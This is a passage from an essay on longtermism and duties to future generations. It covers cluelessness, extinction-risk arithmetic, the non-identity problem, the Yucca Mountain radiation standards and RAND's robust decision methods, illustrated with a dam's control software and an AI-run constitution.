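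Complex cluelessness arises when we have real reasons to expect both good and bad effects but no clear way to weigh them. The dam team's extra testing makes a flood less likely. But because of it, more families may settle below the dam, and the operators may decide they no longer need to practise with the hand controls. These effects do not cancel out by symmetry. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

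Greaves and MacAskill answer that work on AI safety at least aims to make AI safer, and that it would be too pessimistic to think it just as likely to backfire. They take more seriously the worry that we may be missing the most important considerations. A medieval longtermist would not have known to speed up the scientific revolution, and might have backed spreading Christianity by force. They recommend including a catch-all category for possibilities nobody has thought of, and then acting on the best estimates available. This is sensible advice, but a medieval longtermist could have followed it and still supported spreading Christianity by force.

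Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) develops the problem for people who hold a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. On one natural rule, they can call one option better than another only if it does more good on every probability in the range. If a safety project does more good than bednets on some of those probabilities and less on others, they can call neither option better. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that a reasonable range would include figures low enough to favor bednets, but they are more confident that nobody could reasonably hold such a low figure as a single estimate. Engineers at the dam can narrow their range by counting the new houses and testing the operators, but it is much harder to see what anyone could count to narrow the range for effects a thousand years away.

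### If the danger never passes

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that protection against extinction is worth less when the danger is greater. If humanity will also face high risks in every later century, surviving this one gains less than it seems.

If the chance of extinction is the same every year, the expected number of remaining years is roughly one divided by that chance, just as it takes an average of six throws to roll a six. At 1% a year, humanity can expect about 100 more years, and at 0.1%, about 1,000. Eliminating one year's risk therefore adds only about one expected year, however large the risk is, because it removes either a 1% chance of losing 100 years or a 0.1% chance of losing 1,000.

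The next table applies this to Greaves and MacAskill's figures. It assumes that there are ten billion lives a century and that spending $1 billion cuts the present risk by 0.001 percentage points without affecting any later risk.

| Extinction risk in each later year | Expected remaining years | Future lives saved by $1 billion | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 100,000 | $10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 million | $1,000 |
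| 0.01% | 10,000 | 10 million | $100 |
| 0.0001% | 1 million | 1 billion | $1 |

Bednets, at $4,000 per life saved, are more cost-effective than safety spending in the top row and less cost-effective in the others. If humanity faced a 17% chance of extinction every century, the yearly risk would be about 0.19%, and saving a life through safety spending would cost about $1,900. That is still about twice as cost-effective as bednets, but the advantage could easily disappear if the estimate of safety spending's effect were slightly too generous.

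Longtermists who think present risk is high usually argue that we live in a "time of perils", and that risk will fall to a very low level once humanity learns to control its technology. Surviving until then would be worth a great deal. Thorstad finds little support for this assumption in *High risk, low reward*. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2024) argues that three common errors inflate the estimated value of reducing extinction risk, and that correcting them may threaten the case for reducing it.

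Another reply is that the long-run risk of extinction may be low even if it never changes. *Extinction risk and longtermism* cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks the common figure of 0.1% a year is at least ten times too high. If 0.1% and 0.01% are equally credible, humanity's expected remaining time is the average of 1,000 and 10,000 years, or 5,500. Averaging the two risks instead would give about 1,800. The lower estimate counts for more because most of the expected future lies in the worlds where it is true.

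### Benefits that later events cancel

Events other than extinction can also cut short the benefit of present work. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* models this by comparing two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes would give people about 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on preventing catastrophes would slightly raise the chance that humanity still exists in a thousand years, and the model adds up the benefits after that date.

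Tarsney first estimates how much $1 million raises that chance. He assumes that if everyone on Earth worked on nothing else for a thousand years, they could raise it by at least one percentage point. A million dollars would hire ten people for a year, and their share of that increase is two in 100 trillion. He deliberately uses an estimate he considers far too pessimistic.

He then allows for events that cancel the benefit. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the research saved. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved and taken its place, so that our survival made less difference than it seemed. Each year there is some chance of a cancelling event, and that chance works like a discount rate, steadily shrinking the benefit one can expect in later years. If humanity stays on Earth and never grows, the result is approximately:

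expected benefit = increase in chance of survival × value of one year of civilisation ÷ yearly rate of cancelling events

Tarsney values a year of civilisation at six billion years of healthy life. If humanity stays on Earth, research beats public health only if events that would cancel its effect happen less often than about once in 80 million years, which is a very demanding condition. If humanity eventually settles other stars, the number it reaches grows with the cube of time, and such events need only be rarer than about once in 7,400 years. The result for Earth also depends heavily on his deliberately pessimistic assumptions. If $1 million raised the chance of survival by one in ten billion, and civilisation became a hundred times as valuable as today's, research would beat public health even if a cancelling event happened about every 170 years.

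Later events can also cancel the effect of safety work on a single system. At the dam, an engineer might find the fault, or the owner might replace the software. If there is a 5% chance each year that one of these happens, the team's fix makes a difference for about twenty years on average. For an AI-enforced constitution, the chance could be far lower, because its designers would have tried to prevent changes. A safeguard is worth most when it will last and when nobody would add it later if the team did not. Tarsney suspects that later people would often undo reforms to institutions and values, or would have achieved them on their own, so he expects preventing extinction to do more good.

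### Tiny probabilities of vast value

Tarsney's thresholds matter less once we account for uncertainty about the rate of cancelling events. He assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to humanity settling the stars, and then 1 in 1,000 to cancelling events happening as rarely as once in a million years. Under those assumptions, the research is worth about 47 times as much as the health programmes, even though his other assumptions are pessimistic. Nearly all of that value comes from the one-in-a-million chance that both are true. Tarsney thinks that in some versions of the calculation, the possibilities that decide the result could have a joint probability of one in a billion billion or less.

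Many people balk at acting on tiny chances of enormous benefits. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (a billion billion). The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly save no one and let the thousand die. Greaves and MacAskill call willingness to take such gambles fanaticism, and regard it as one of the most plausible places for their argument to fail.

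Fanaticism is the view that a tiny chance of a large enough benefit can be better than a certain but modest one. One argument for it is that rejecting it also has strange results. Suppose there is a long series of gambles, each with a slightly lower chance of winning and a vastly larger prize than the last. Anyone with consistent preferences who prefers the first gamble to the final one must at some step refuse a larger prize because it is slightly less likely, however large the increase in the prize and however small the drop in probability.

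The other reply is that the probabilities may not be so tiny. If $1 billion has a 1-in-100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe, society is acting on better odds than a cyclist who wears a helmet against a one-in-a-million risk of death. The comparison doesn't hold for an individual donor, who might have a one-in-ten-billion chance of making the difference by giving $10,000 to a project on a similar scale.

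The helmet comparison covers only the chance of preventing the catastrophe, while Tarsney's figures also include the chance that the future turns out to be vast. The cautious estimate of 100 trillion people avoids much of this difficulty because it gives no weight to space settlement or digital minds, and AI safety still does well under it. But the estimate assumes that humanity can expect to last about a million years.

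### How much effort, and where it stops

On this view, we should keep adding safety effort until the next dollar, or the next month of delay, would do more good elsewhere. Because so many lives are at stake, that point may be far off. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a million lives on the cautious population estimate and ten quadrillion on the main one, which is more than a million times the number of people alive today.

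Delaying a technology also seems to sacrifice little. If humanity can expect another million years and a one-year delay loses one of them, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one in a million. The people who would have been cured during that year still count, but they are a very small part of the total.

Shulman and Thornley object that a government that followed the argument would impose extreme sacrifices on the present generation for minuscule reductions in risk. Most people care only to a limited extent whether future generations exist, so voters would reject the policy. This is an objection to using the argument to guide democratic governments, and it leaves open whether the argument is sound.

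Greaves and MacAskill suggest that there may be a limit to how much sacrifice morality can require, and say that society today is nowhere near any plausible limit. They also don't think the argument would justify atrocities, since some acts may be wrong however much good they would do. Both replies are reasonable, but they rely on limits from other parts of morality, because adding up the benefits to present and future people doesn't by itself establish when we have done enough.

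Falling returns could limit how much AI safety spending this calculation supports, because the best projects come first and later money does less. Suppose the AI estimate based on the cautious population figure holds at $1 billion a year, roughly what the world now spends on AI safety, and the good done by the next dollar halves whenever spending doubles. The next dollar would then do as much good in AI safety as in bednets once AI safety spending reached about $4 trillion a year, between 3% and 4% of the world's economic output. With a billion billion future people, spending would have to reach hundreds of times the world's output before the two were equal. The limit therefore depends heavily on a guess about future population that nobody can check.

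Greaves and Tarsney (2023) note in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard case for longtermism concerns what the next dollar would achieve now. They leave open how much of society's resources longtermism could justify spending. Greaves and MacAskill say they aren't sure their thesis would still hold in a world that already devoted 10% of its output to the long-term future.

The dam team can calculate the most it should spend on removing the fault, because its software will serve a few thousand people for about sixty years. If the fault is expected to cause 12 deaths, then at $10 million a life the team should spend up to $120 million. The people designing the AI-enforced constitution have no such limit to guide them, because they don't know how many people will live under it or when it will end.

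## Duties to people who cannot be named

The calculations so far, whether for a dam's software or an AI-run constitution, depend on how many people the system will affect. Some philosophers think we should start instead with what the team owes each person. A landlord who knows that a balcony is loose owes the next tenant a repair, whether one person moves in or six. On this view, each person in the valley in year fifty has an individual claim against the team, and that claim doesn't grow with the number of people affected. This would limit the team's duty. But a duty of this kind has to be owed to someone, and the non-identity problem makes it hard to say who that is.

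### Whom did the careless team wrong?

The woman whose home floods in year fifty, here called Ana, was born only because the team chose the careless design and delivered it a year early. Under the careful design, another woman, Beth, would be living on the same street in a dry house. Ana has lost her home at thirty, but she is glad to be alive.

Parfit made cases like this famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* traces the puzzle to three beliefs that most people share. The first is that an act is wrong only if it makes things worse for somebody, now or later. The second is that giving someone a life worth living does not make things worse for them if their only alternative was never to exist. The third is that the careless team acted wrongly. These beliefs can't all be true, because the careless design didn't make Ana worse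 off than she would otherwise have been, and Beth never existed to be deprived of anything.

In one of Parfit's examples, a community buries its nuclear waste cheaply in a place that is safe from earthquakes for several centuries, and enjoys a higher standard of living as a result. Much later, an earthquake releases radiation, which gives people born afterwards a disease that kills them at about forty. None of the victims would have existed if the community had chosen a safer policy.

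The problem does not arise for children already born. A five-year-old in the valley today will be fifty-five in year fifty, and the careless design leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. If few people move in or out, and the valley's age structure in year fifty is roughly that of the United States today, about a third of its residents will be people who are alive now.

The puzzle also doesn't arise for choices that don't affect who is born. Suppose an engineer finds the fault in year forty-nine and ignores it. Ana is twenty-nine by then and exists whatever the engineer does, so the engineer wrongs her directly. Much of the safety effort on a long-lived system is upkeep of this kind. The puzzle is hardest for decisions made at the start that cause harm more than a lifetime later, such as publishing a model's weights or writing a permanent constitution.

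### Ways to explain the wrong

Parfit himself responded by giving up the first belief. He proposed that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would otherwise have lived. On this view, as in the longtermists' comparison of two valleys, an outcome can be worse even if nobody has a complaint.

This works well for Ana and Beth, but the number of people in the valley may also depend on the design, and extending the principle to populations of different sizes has proved very difficult. If we add up everyone's well-being, a huge population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that at least some such impersonal theories lead directly to it. People who start from justice also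 wanted to explain why the team owed something to Ana, and the principle doesn't do that.

Another reply is that an act can violate people's rights without leaving them worse off. The philosopher James Woodward gave the example of an airline that refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes, so the refusal saves his life, but the airline still violated his rights. Ana could similarly say that anyone living in the valley is entitled to reasonable protection from floods, and that the team denied her this even though its choice led to her birth. The editorial in the Intergenerational Justice Review's *Existential and unknown risks for future generations (II)* (2022) summarises a similar argument by Christoph Herrler that all present and future people are entitled to a minimum standard of living, including food, water and a safe environment.

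A closely related proposal changes the definition of harm. We usually say that someone is harmed if they are worse off than they would otherwise have been. Unruh (2024) discusses an alternative on which a person is harmed if they are badly off relative to a fixed threshold. On this view, if losing her home leaves Ana below the threshold, the team has harmed her, whether or not she would have existed under the other design. Axel Gosseries, whose book Unruh examines, considers this solution and rejects it.

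The threshold produces some odd results. If Ana is wealthy and well insured, the flood may leave her above it, and then the team hasn't harmed her, however careless it was. If the valley is so poor that everyone born there will fall below the threshold whatever the team does, the team seems to harm them all. It would be more reasonable to hold the team responsible only for shortfalls it could have prevented for whoever lived there.

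Parfit also doubted that rights could solve the whole problem, because people in Ana's position might waive them. Ana may not regret the team's choice, since she knows she owes her life to the careless design. But the team can't ask her in advance, and it has no good reason to assume that everyone whose home it floods will be as forgiving.

A simpler answer is that we have a duty not to leave hazards for whoever comes along. If a company's baby food poisoned an infant, no one would excuse the company because the infant was conceived after the jar left the factory. The flood harms Ana because it leaves her worse off than she was the day before, whatever caused her to be born. Knowing that somebody would live below the gates was enough to give the team a duty of care.

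This seems the most useful reply for people building AI systems, because they can act on it without knowing anything about Ana. It covers less than the other replies, though. The team breaches this duty by leaving a dangerous gate, but perhaps not by failing to add something that would have improved later residents' lives. The duty also doesn't settle how much danger is too much.

Another reply appeals to probability. Before the team chooses a design, any particular possible person has a tiny chance of being born under either one. Suppose Ana's chance is one in a trillion both ways, and her life would contain 80 units of well-being under the careful design and 60 under the careless one. The careless design then lowers her expected well-being from 80 trillionths of a unit to 60 trillionths, so it is worse for her in expectation. But a loss of 20 trillionths of a unit is far too small to explain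 why ruining someone's home is a serious wrong. Adding up the losses of every possible person would give a substantial total, but the argument would then depend on summing benefits again.

### What one generation owes another

Even if future people have claims on us, we still need to know what they are owed. Ordinary ideas of fairness between people who cooperate do not help much, because future people cannot repay the living.

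The American philosopher John Rawls tried to get around this in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and later work. He imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing their place in it or which generation they belong to. They would choose a rule for saving that they would want every earlier generation to have followed. Each generation would pass on its knowledge, culture and just institutions, along with enough capital to keep those institutions going. Poor societies would save less than rich ones, and once just institutions were secure, no further net saving would be required. Unlike the longtermist calculation, this just savings principle limits what the living owe. It applies to a whole society's savings, so it gives the dam team little guidance. It bears more directly on the AI-run constitution, since Rawls thought later generations were owed just institutions, and people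 who inherited an unjust government they could not repair would be denied them.

In his 1991 lecture *Sustainability: An Economist's Perspective*, Robert Solow concluded that because nobody knows what later people will want, we owe them the capacity to be as well off as we are rather than particular things. He made an exception for a few irreplaceable things, such as the Grand Canyon. In his view, a generation may use up its oil if it leaves behind enough machinery, knowledge or other resources to make up for it.

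The political philosopher Brian Barry thought that later people's tastes were an unreliable guide even if we could predict them, because people who had grown up among plastic trees might be perfectly satisfied with them. In *Sustainability and Intergenerational Justice* (1997), he argued that we should leave later people the opportunity to live good lives as they understand them, which should include the opportunity to live well as we understand it.

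At the dam, Solow's view might allow the team to ruin the fishery if the valley gained enough cheap electricity in return. Barry would ask whether residents who wanted a living river could still have one. Both views give the team a reason to build software that later residents can alter. Neither makes it easy to compensate for deaths, because benefits to survivors, such as better schools, don't help the people who drowned.

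Trusteeship is an older idea. A trustee looks after property for someone else, must manage it prudently, and may not use it up for personal gain. Edmund Burke described society as a partnership between the dead, the living and those yet to be born. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 calls each generation a "trustee of the environment for succeeding generations". The idea suits the team quite well, because the team controls something that later people will depend on.

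Ordinary trustees have to answer to the people they serve, who can take them to court. Third Bit's blog essay *What We Owe the Future* objects to trustees who appoint themselves on behalf of people who don't yet exist and so cannot contradict them. Its examples include OpenAI, whose mission to benefit "all humanity" casts its leaders as trustees of civilisation. Some countries have tried to give future people a representative. In 1993 the Philippine Supreme Court let a group of children sue the government on behalf of later generations, and Wales has a commissioner for their interests.

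Later people might also object to being ruled by the dead, even if the dead meant well. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living, and that every constitution should expire after 19 years. People living under an AI-enforced constitution might be rich and safe and still complain that nobody had asked them and that they could not change it. The non-identity problem has less force here, because their complaint doesn't depend on being worse off than they would have been. Ordinary constitutions also bind people who never agreed to them, and rules that are hard to amend can protect later people from a temporary majority, but later people can still change those rules.

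### How the United States tried to protect people 10,000 years away

Governments have already had to decide how well to protect people they will never meet. The United States planned to bury up to 70,000 metric tons of nuclear waste under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The waste includes iodine-129, which takes 17 million years to lose half its radioactivity, compared with about 5,000 years of recorded human history.

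In 1992 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to write safety standards for the site that were "based upon and consistent with" advice from the National Academy of Sciences. The academy reported in 1995 that scientists could assess most of the site's physical behaviour for about a million years, and that the highest radiation doses might not come for tens or hundreds of thousands of years. It found no scientific basis for ending the standard at 10,000 years and recommended applying it at the time of greatest risk, within the period when the geology stayed stable.

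The EPA's 2001 rule limited the yearly dose to 15 millirem, but only for the first 10,000 years. An average American receives roughly 300 millirem a year from natural sources. For later years, the Department of Energy had to calculate and publish the peak dose but did not have to keep it below any limit.

To apply the limit, the agency had to specify whose dose it was measuring, so it used a hypothetical person who lives about 18 kilometres south of the repository and eats and drinks much as people in the nearby town of Amargosa Valley do today. In its forecasts, the department had to allow for changes in geology, groundwater and climate, but it held society, technology and human biology at their present state. The limit therefore protected whoever turned out to live there, and nobody had to identify them or determine whether the repository had affected their birth.

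Nevada and several environmental groups challenged the rule, and in *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004) the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit struck down the 10,000-year limit. The judges held that the EPA had rejected the academy's advice when the law required it to act consistently with that advice. They did not base the decision on any right of future people. They said the case might have been very different if the agency had started from the academy's recommendation and then adjusted it for policy reasons, and that Congress could authorise a departure from the advice.

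The environmental groups could sue only because of harm to a living person. Ed Goedhart, a member of two of the groups, lived and worked eighteen miles from the mountain. The D.C. Circuit accepted that radioactive material might not reach his community for thousands of years, but held that living beside the planned burial site was enough harm. The ruling benefited people in the year 12,000 because their interests happened to match his.

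The EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008) extended the standard to a million years. The limit stayed at 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years and rose to 100 after that, where an earlier draft would have allowed 350. The agency loosened the limit mainly because forecasts become less reliable over time. It modelled an imaginary repository that exactly met the 15-millirem limit in year 10,000, and found that the range of likely doses had grown about a hundredfold by the time doses peaked. It also noted that 100 millirem a year is a widely accepted limit for the public today, and argued that fairness between generations does not require the same limit at all times.

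The argument from uncertainty is only partly convincing. Unreliable forecasts make it harder to prove that a repository will meet a strict limit, but they don't justify exposing someone in year 20,000 to nearly seven times the dose allowed in year 9,000. A regulator could equally respond to uncertainty by requiring a larger safety margin. The comparison with present limits is stronger, because it uses a level of risk that we accept for ourselves. But today's 100-millirem limit is meant to cover a person's exposure from all regulated sources combined, and the 2008 rule lets one site use all of it.

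Nobody has tested the standard in practice. The Department of Energy applied for a licence in June 2008, but Congress stopped funding the project a few years later and the repository was never built.

### Four principles from 1997

While the EPA was still working on its first rule, the Department of Energy wanted advice on how to divide money between risks to people now and risks to people much later, for example in cleaning up old weapons sites. It turned to the National Academy of Public Administration, which advises governments on how to run their programmes. The National Academy of Public Administration's *Deciding for the Future* (1997) recommends four principles:

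- Trustee: every generation has a duty to protect the interests of later ones.
- Sustainability: no generation should deprive later ones of the opportunity for a quality of life comparable to its own.
- Chain of obligation: each generation's first duty is to the living and the generations that come next, so concrete hazards in the near future take priority over hypothetical ones in the distant future.
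- Precaution: people should not take actions that realistically threaten irreversible harm or catastrophe unless there is a compelling need, either now or later.

The third principle comes with a method that the panel calls the "rolling present". Each generation gives the next the skills, resources and opportunities to deal with the problems it leaves behind. The next generation reviews the old decisions in light of its own values and knowledge, then equips its successors in the same way. At the dam, the team would train the engineers who take over, and those engineers would later train their own replacements.

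The panel saw a weakness in the rolling present, which tends to miss "time bombs", risks that leave the next few generations unharmed and then do serious damage. An example would be a fault in the gate software that appears only at a river level that won't occur for eighty years. Each group of engineers could inherit a system that had always worked and pass it on in good faith.

The fourth principle is meant to cover such cases. The panel's example is a 1957 explosion at Chelyabinsk in Russia, where a tank of liquid nuclear waste lost its cooling. The contamination spread over more than 1,000 square kilometres, and about 10,000 people had to leave. The panel argued that any plausible threat of a similar accident in the far future should count heavily against storing liquid waste near the surface, even if that were considerably cheaper than solidifying and burying it.

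The panel said officials must balance the principles case by case, but not how much weight each should have. Its simple ranking of risks put those that are high for both present and future people first, those high only for the present second, and those high only for the future third. It admitted that this ranking was inadequate for the decisions administrators face. The principles are still useful as a list of questions for the team, and the warning about time bombs is probably the most valuable part.

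The rolling present also conflicts with the reasoning behind deep burial. In a 1995 opinion quoted by the EPA, an international committee of nuclear-waste experts thought permanent burial more ethical than guarded storage, because later societies might neglect the stores. The committee wanted to spare later people the work, while the panel expected them to do some of it, provided that each generation equipped the next.

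### Where the comparison with AI fails

Nuclear waste in a tunnel is passive. It gives off heat and radiation at rates physicists can calculate, and it reaches people through water and rock that geologists can study. The EPA bases its forecasts on about two million years of geological evidence about the site. An AI system, by contrast, responds to what people ask of it and to the equipment around it, and other people can copy, retrain or attack it. Its danger does not decline at a fixed rate. Some AI systems become less dangerous as better defences appear, and others may become more dangerous as people find new uses for them.

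The National Academy of Sciences was confident only in predictions about the physical side of Yucca Mountain. It thought predictions of human activity were good for decades, or at most a few hundred years. The EPA could work around this by assuming that people in the distant future will drink water and grow food as people do now, since a radiation dose depends on little else about them. A developer can't rely on a similar assumption for a published model, because the harm it does depends almost entirely on how people use it. By the academy's standard, a safety forecast for such a model might be credible for a few decades at best.

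The 2022 editorial in the Intergenerational Justice Review compares climate change to a ship whose crew know there is a cliff ahead in the fog but not exactly where it is. It compares AI to a ship sailing into the Bermuda Triangle, where other ships have vanished and no one knows why. Nuclear waste is more like climate change in this respect. The Bermuda Triangle comparison fits some AI systems better than others, since the dam team, for example, knows what a flood does.

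AI systems also benefit later people, whereas nuclear waste leaves them almost nothing but danger, because earlier people have already used the electricity. The software that puts a resident of the valley at risk in year fifty may also keep her safe. Nobody can switch off plutonium's radioactivity, but someone may be able to correct or switch off the dam's software quite cheaply in year thirty.

### How much effort a threshold requires

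Suppose the team accepts that nobody in the valley should face more than a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of drowning because of its software. The fault described earlier creates a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of a flood that kills everyone, which is ten times the limit. The team therefore owes the residents a repair, however many live there.

The next table compares this with the sum of benefits over sixty years, at $10 million a life.

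| People in the valley | Most the team should spend to remove the fault, on a sum of benefits | Expected deaths if the team reduces the risk only to the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $1.2 million | 0.012 |
| 2,000 | $120 million | 1.2 |
| 2 million | $120 billion | 1,200 |

If the repair costs $5 million and only 20 people live below the dam, a team that adds up benefits would leave the fault in place, while the threshold requires the repair. The threshold protects small communities, and the team does not have to guess the valley's future population. But if 2 million people live below the dam, a team that has met the threshold owes nothing more, even though its software can still be expected to kill 1,200 of them. If another $1 million would halve that number, it is very hard to believe that the team may keep the money. The threshold is therefore more plausible as a minimum requirement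 than as the team's whole duty.

Choosing the threshold is harder. No design removes all risk, and the old gates were risky too. If each resident had an absolute right not to be drowned by the team's software, the team could not install any. If residents have a right only to have their risk kept below some level, someone who drowns because of a system that met the standard has not been wronged, which her family may find hard to accept. Someone also has to justify the level, and that usually means asking how much safety is worth its cost. The 1997 precautionary principle has the same difficulty, because it allows even a catastrophic risk if there is a compelling need.

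One way to limit the weighing is to hold later people's risk to the level people accept for themselves today, which is how the National Academy of Sciences described fairness between generations. If the dam's owner would not expose today's residents to more than a 1-in-100,000 risk, the team should apply the same limit in year fifty. This rule is clear and practical, but today's residents may accept a risk because they get cheap electricity and can complain to the owner, advantages that later residents may not have.

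Small risks also add up. If a hundred AI systems each expose a person to a 1-in-100,000 yearly risk, the total is about 1 in 1,000 a year, even though every developer has met the standard. Radiation regulators deal with this by setting one limit for a single site and a higher one for a person's total exposure. No regulator keeps a comparable total for AI.

*The Threshold Problem in Intergenerational Justice* recommends leaving a margin when we don't know exactly where an ecological limit lies. It argues that governments should rule out policies that deliberately test such limits and put more into protection than seems strictly necessary. The dam team can leave a similar margin by designing for a flood much larger than any on record. A developer about to publish a model's weights can't easily do this, because nobody can say within a factor of ten, or perhaps a thousand, how likely the model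 is to cause a catastrophe over the next fifty years.

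## Planning when no probabilities can be trusted

If estimates of a catastrophe's likelihood differ by a factor of a thousand, a plan that suits one may be badly wrong under another. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, have worked on decisions like this since about 2000. When people can't agree on the models or the probabilities, they advise planners to look for a plan that fails in few plausible futures rather than the best plan for a single forecast.

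*General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* describes how London faced such a decision about its flood defences. The Thames Estuary 2100 project set out to strengthen the walls along the river for the next century. Building them too low would leave historic parts of the city open to flooding, and building them too high would waste billions of pounds. Climate models couldn't determine the right height because they don't predict local conditions reliably, and even global forecasts are very uncertain that far ahead. The planners therefore added ideas from the new methods to their ordinary decision analysis.

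### How Robust Decision Making works

Analysts using Robust Decision Making, a RAND method, start with a plan and look for futures in which it would fail. In ordinary analysis, they would instead predict the future and then choose the plan that suits the prediction. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the method with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to a fast-growing part of Southern California. In 2005 the agency planned to meet rising demand by using 75% more groundwater and seven times as much recycled water. It had not considered climate change, so in 2007 RAND helped it test the plan again.

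1. **Frame the choice.** The people involved agree on their goals, the plans to compare and the things they can't predict. The agency decided that its plan failed if the total cost, including the cost of any shortages, came out at least 20% above the original best estimate. The unknowns included future rainfall, the price of imported water and whether the agency would meet its own recycling targets.
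2. **Run each plan through many futures.** A computer model worked out what the 2005 plan would cost up to 2030 in 200 cases, each with a different combination of assumptions.
3. **Find where it fails.** The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 cases. Costs were high when three things happened together: rainfall fell by at least 10%, at least 3% less of the rain soaked into the ground, and climate change reduced imported water by more than expected. If any one of these was missing, the plan did fairly well.
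4. **Revise the plan.** The agency looked for changes that would help in those dry futures, and RAND ran the revised plans through the same 200 cases.
5. **Compare the trade-offs.** The managers then weighed how many failures each revision prevented against how hard it would be to carry out.

Planning could start without agreement on how likely a dry future was. According to RAND, even customers who doubted climate change came to support the revised plan.

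### Plans that include their own warning signs

One simple revision prevented most of the failures. Every five years, the agency would compare its projected supply with projected demand and take corrective action if the gap had grown beyond a preset size. Planners call the measure they monitor a signpost and the preset level a trigger. Adding this check to the 2005 plan, with no other early changes, cut failures from about 120 to about 30. The agency chose a version that also put more into recycling and into storing water from wet years, and that version failed in 25 cases. Making every available improvement at once would have removed almost all the failures but been much harder to do.

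Adaptive pathways extend this idea to a sequence of decisions. Planners map possible actions, showing when each one would stop being good enough and what people could switch to at that point. A city might raise its flood walls a little now and keep land free for a barrier, which it would build only if the sea rose past a certain level. If the sea rose slowly, the city would avoid paying for the barrier.

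The agency's figures come from a model, so they don't measure how much money the plan actually saved. They also depend on somebody making the check every five years and acting on it. A water agency can reasonably expect to have staff in twenty years. The dam team will leave after ten years, so it has to arrange for somebody else to do the checks and for money to pay them.

### Four futures for a large dam

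Suppose the team is working on a much bigger dam and has three plans. Under the minimal plan, it delivers the software after ordinary testing. Under the heavy one-off plan, it does all the safety work before delivery. Under the modest plan, it does less safety work at the start but sets up a fund to pay for later reviews and changes.

The table gives invented losses in $ millions, which include the cost of the safety work and any later damage. The figures in brackets are regrets. A plan's regret in a given future is its loss minus the smallest loss among the three plans in that future.

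| Plan | Owner retires the system early | Long life with maintainers | Long life without maintainers | Users' needs change | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal effort | 0 (0) | 30 (0) | 250 (150) | 150 (80) | 150 |
| Heavy one-off effort | 80 (80) | 85 (55) | 100 (0) | 180 (110) | 110 |
| Modest effort plus a review fund | 30 (30) | 40 (10) | 110 (10) | 70 (0) | 30 |

Minimal effort is the best plan in two of the four futures, but it does very badly if the software runs for decades with no one looking after it. Heavy effort protects well against that future, but it wastes money if the owner soon replaces the software, or if residents want the river managed differently and the team has built everything around their old wishes. The modest plan is best in only one future, but it is never more than $30 million worse than the best plan, so a team that wanted to minimize its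 greatest regret would choose it.

This also gives a rough limit on spending. The modest plan could cost up to $50 million more in every future before its greatest regret equaled that of heavy effort.

The team can also work out how confident it would have to be in early retirement before minimal effort made sense. Suppose the other three futures are equally likely. If *p* is the probability of early retirement, the expected losses of the two leading plans, in $ millions, are:

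- minimal effort: 430 × (1 − *p*)/3
- modest effort plus a review fund: 30*p* + 220 × (1 − *p*)/3

The two expected losses are equal at $43 million when *p* is 70%, so minimal effort has the lowest expected loss only if early retirement is more than 70% likely. If an owner puts the chance at 50% and an engineer puts it at 10%, neither has a reason to choose minimal effort.

### Why settle for good enough?

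The philosopher John Broome recommends a simpler approach to climate policy, in which planners make their best guess at the probabilities and choose the plan with the highest expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, think the RAND researchers' main worry about this is reasonable. A plan that is best on someone's best guess could be disastrous on other probabilities that the evidence doesn't rule out. This is a reason to want a plan that holds up across many estimates, but it doesn't yet explain why planners should count the futures in which a plan does well enough instead of those in which it does best.

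The economist Herbert Simon argued for accepting a good-enough option because searching for a better one takes time and effort. A shopper who finds a decent apple doesn't inspect every apple in the shop. But once a computer has compared all the plans, settling for a good-enough one saves no time or effort. It could also mean passing over a plan that is better in every future. Mogensen and Thorstad answer that doing well enough in many futures could be a minimum requirement, and planners could use other rules to choose among the plans that meet it.

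Their main defence of "good enough" comes from the study of elections. Suppose 60% of voters want a carbon tax combined with subsidies, and 40% want a tax alone. The combined policy wins. But if there are two combined policies on the ballot, one with larger subsidies, and the 60% split equally between them, the tax alone wins with 40%, even though most voters dislike it. This is less likely to happen under approval voting, in which people vote for every option they find acceptable.

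Mogensen and Thorstad treat each set of probabilities that fits the evidence as a voter, and we can treat the four futures at the dam in much the same way. If each future votes for its best plan, minimal effort wins with two votes out of four. If each instead approves every plan that loses no more than $120 million, minimal effort gets two votes, heavy effort three and the modest plan four. The approval result seems better, because it takes account of how badly minimal effort does when it isn't the best plan.

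But this shows only that approval voting beats one common alternative. Other voting methods let people rank all the options without a cut-off for what is acceptable. Mogensen and Thorstad see this as the strongest obstacle to justifying the rule. At the dam, a $120 million cut-off treats a loss of $121 million as no better than a loss of $250 million, which is hard to defend when the team has the full figures.

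### How the list of plans changes the answer

RAND's researchers usually define a robust plan as one with small regret over a wide range of futures. Regret depends on which plans are being compared, so adding a plan that nobody wants can change which of the others looks best.

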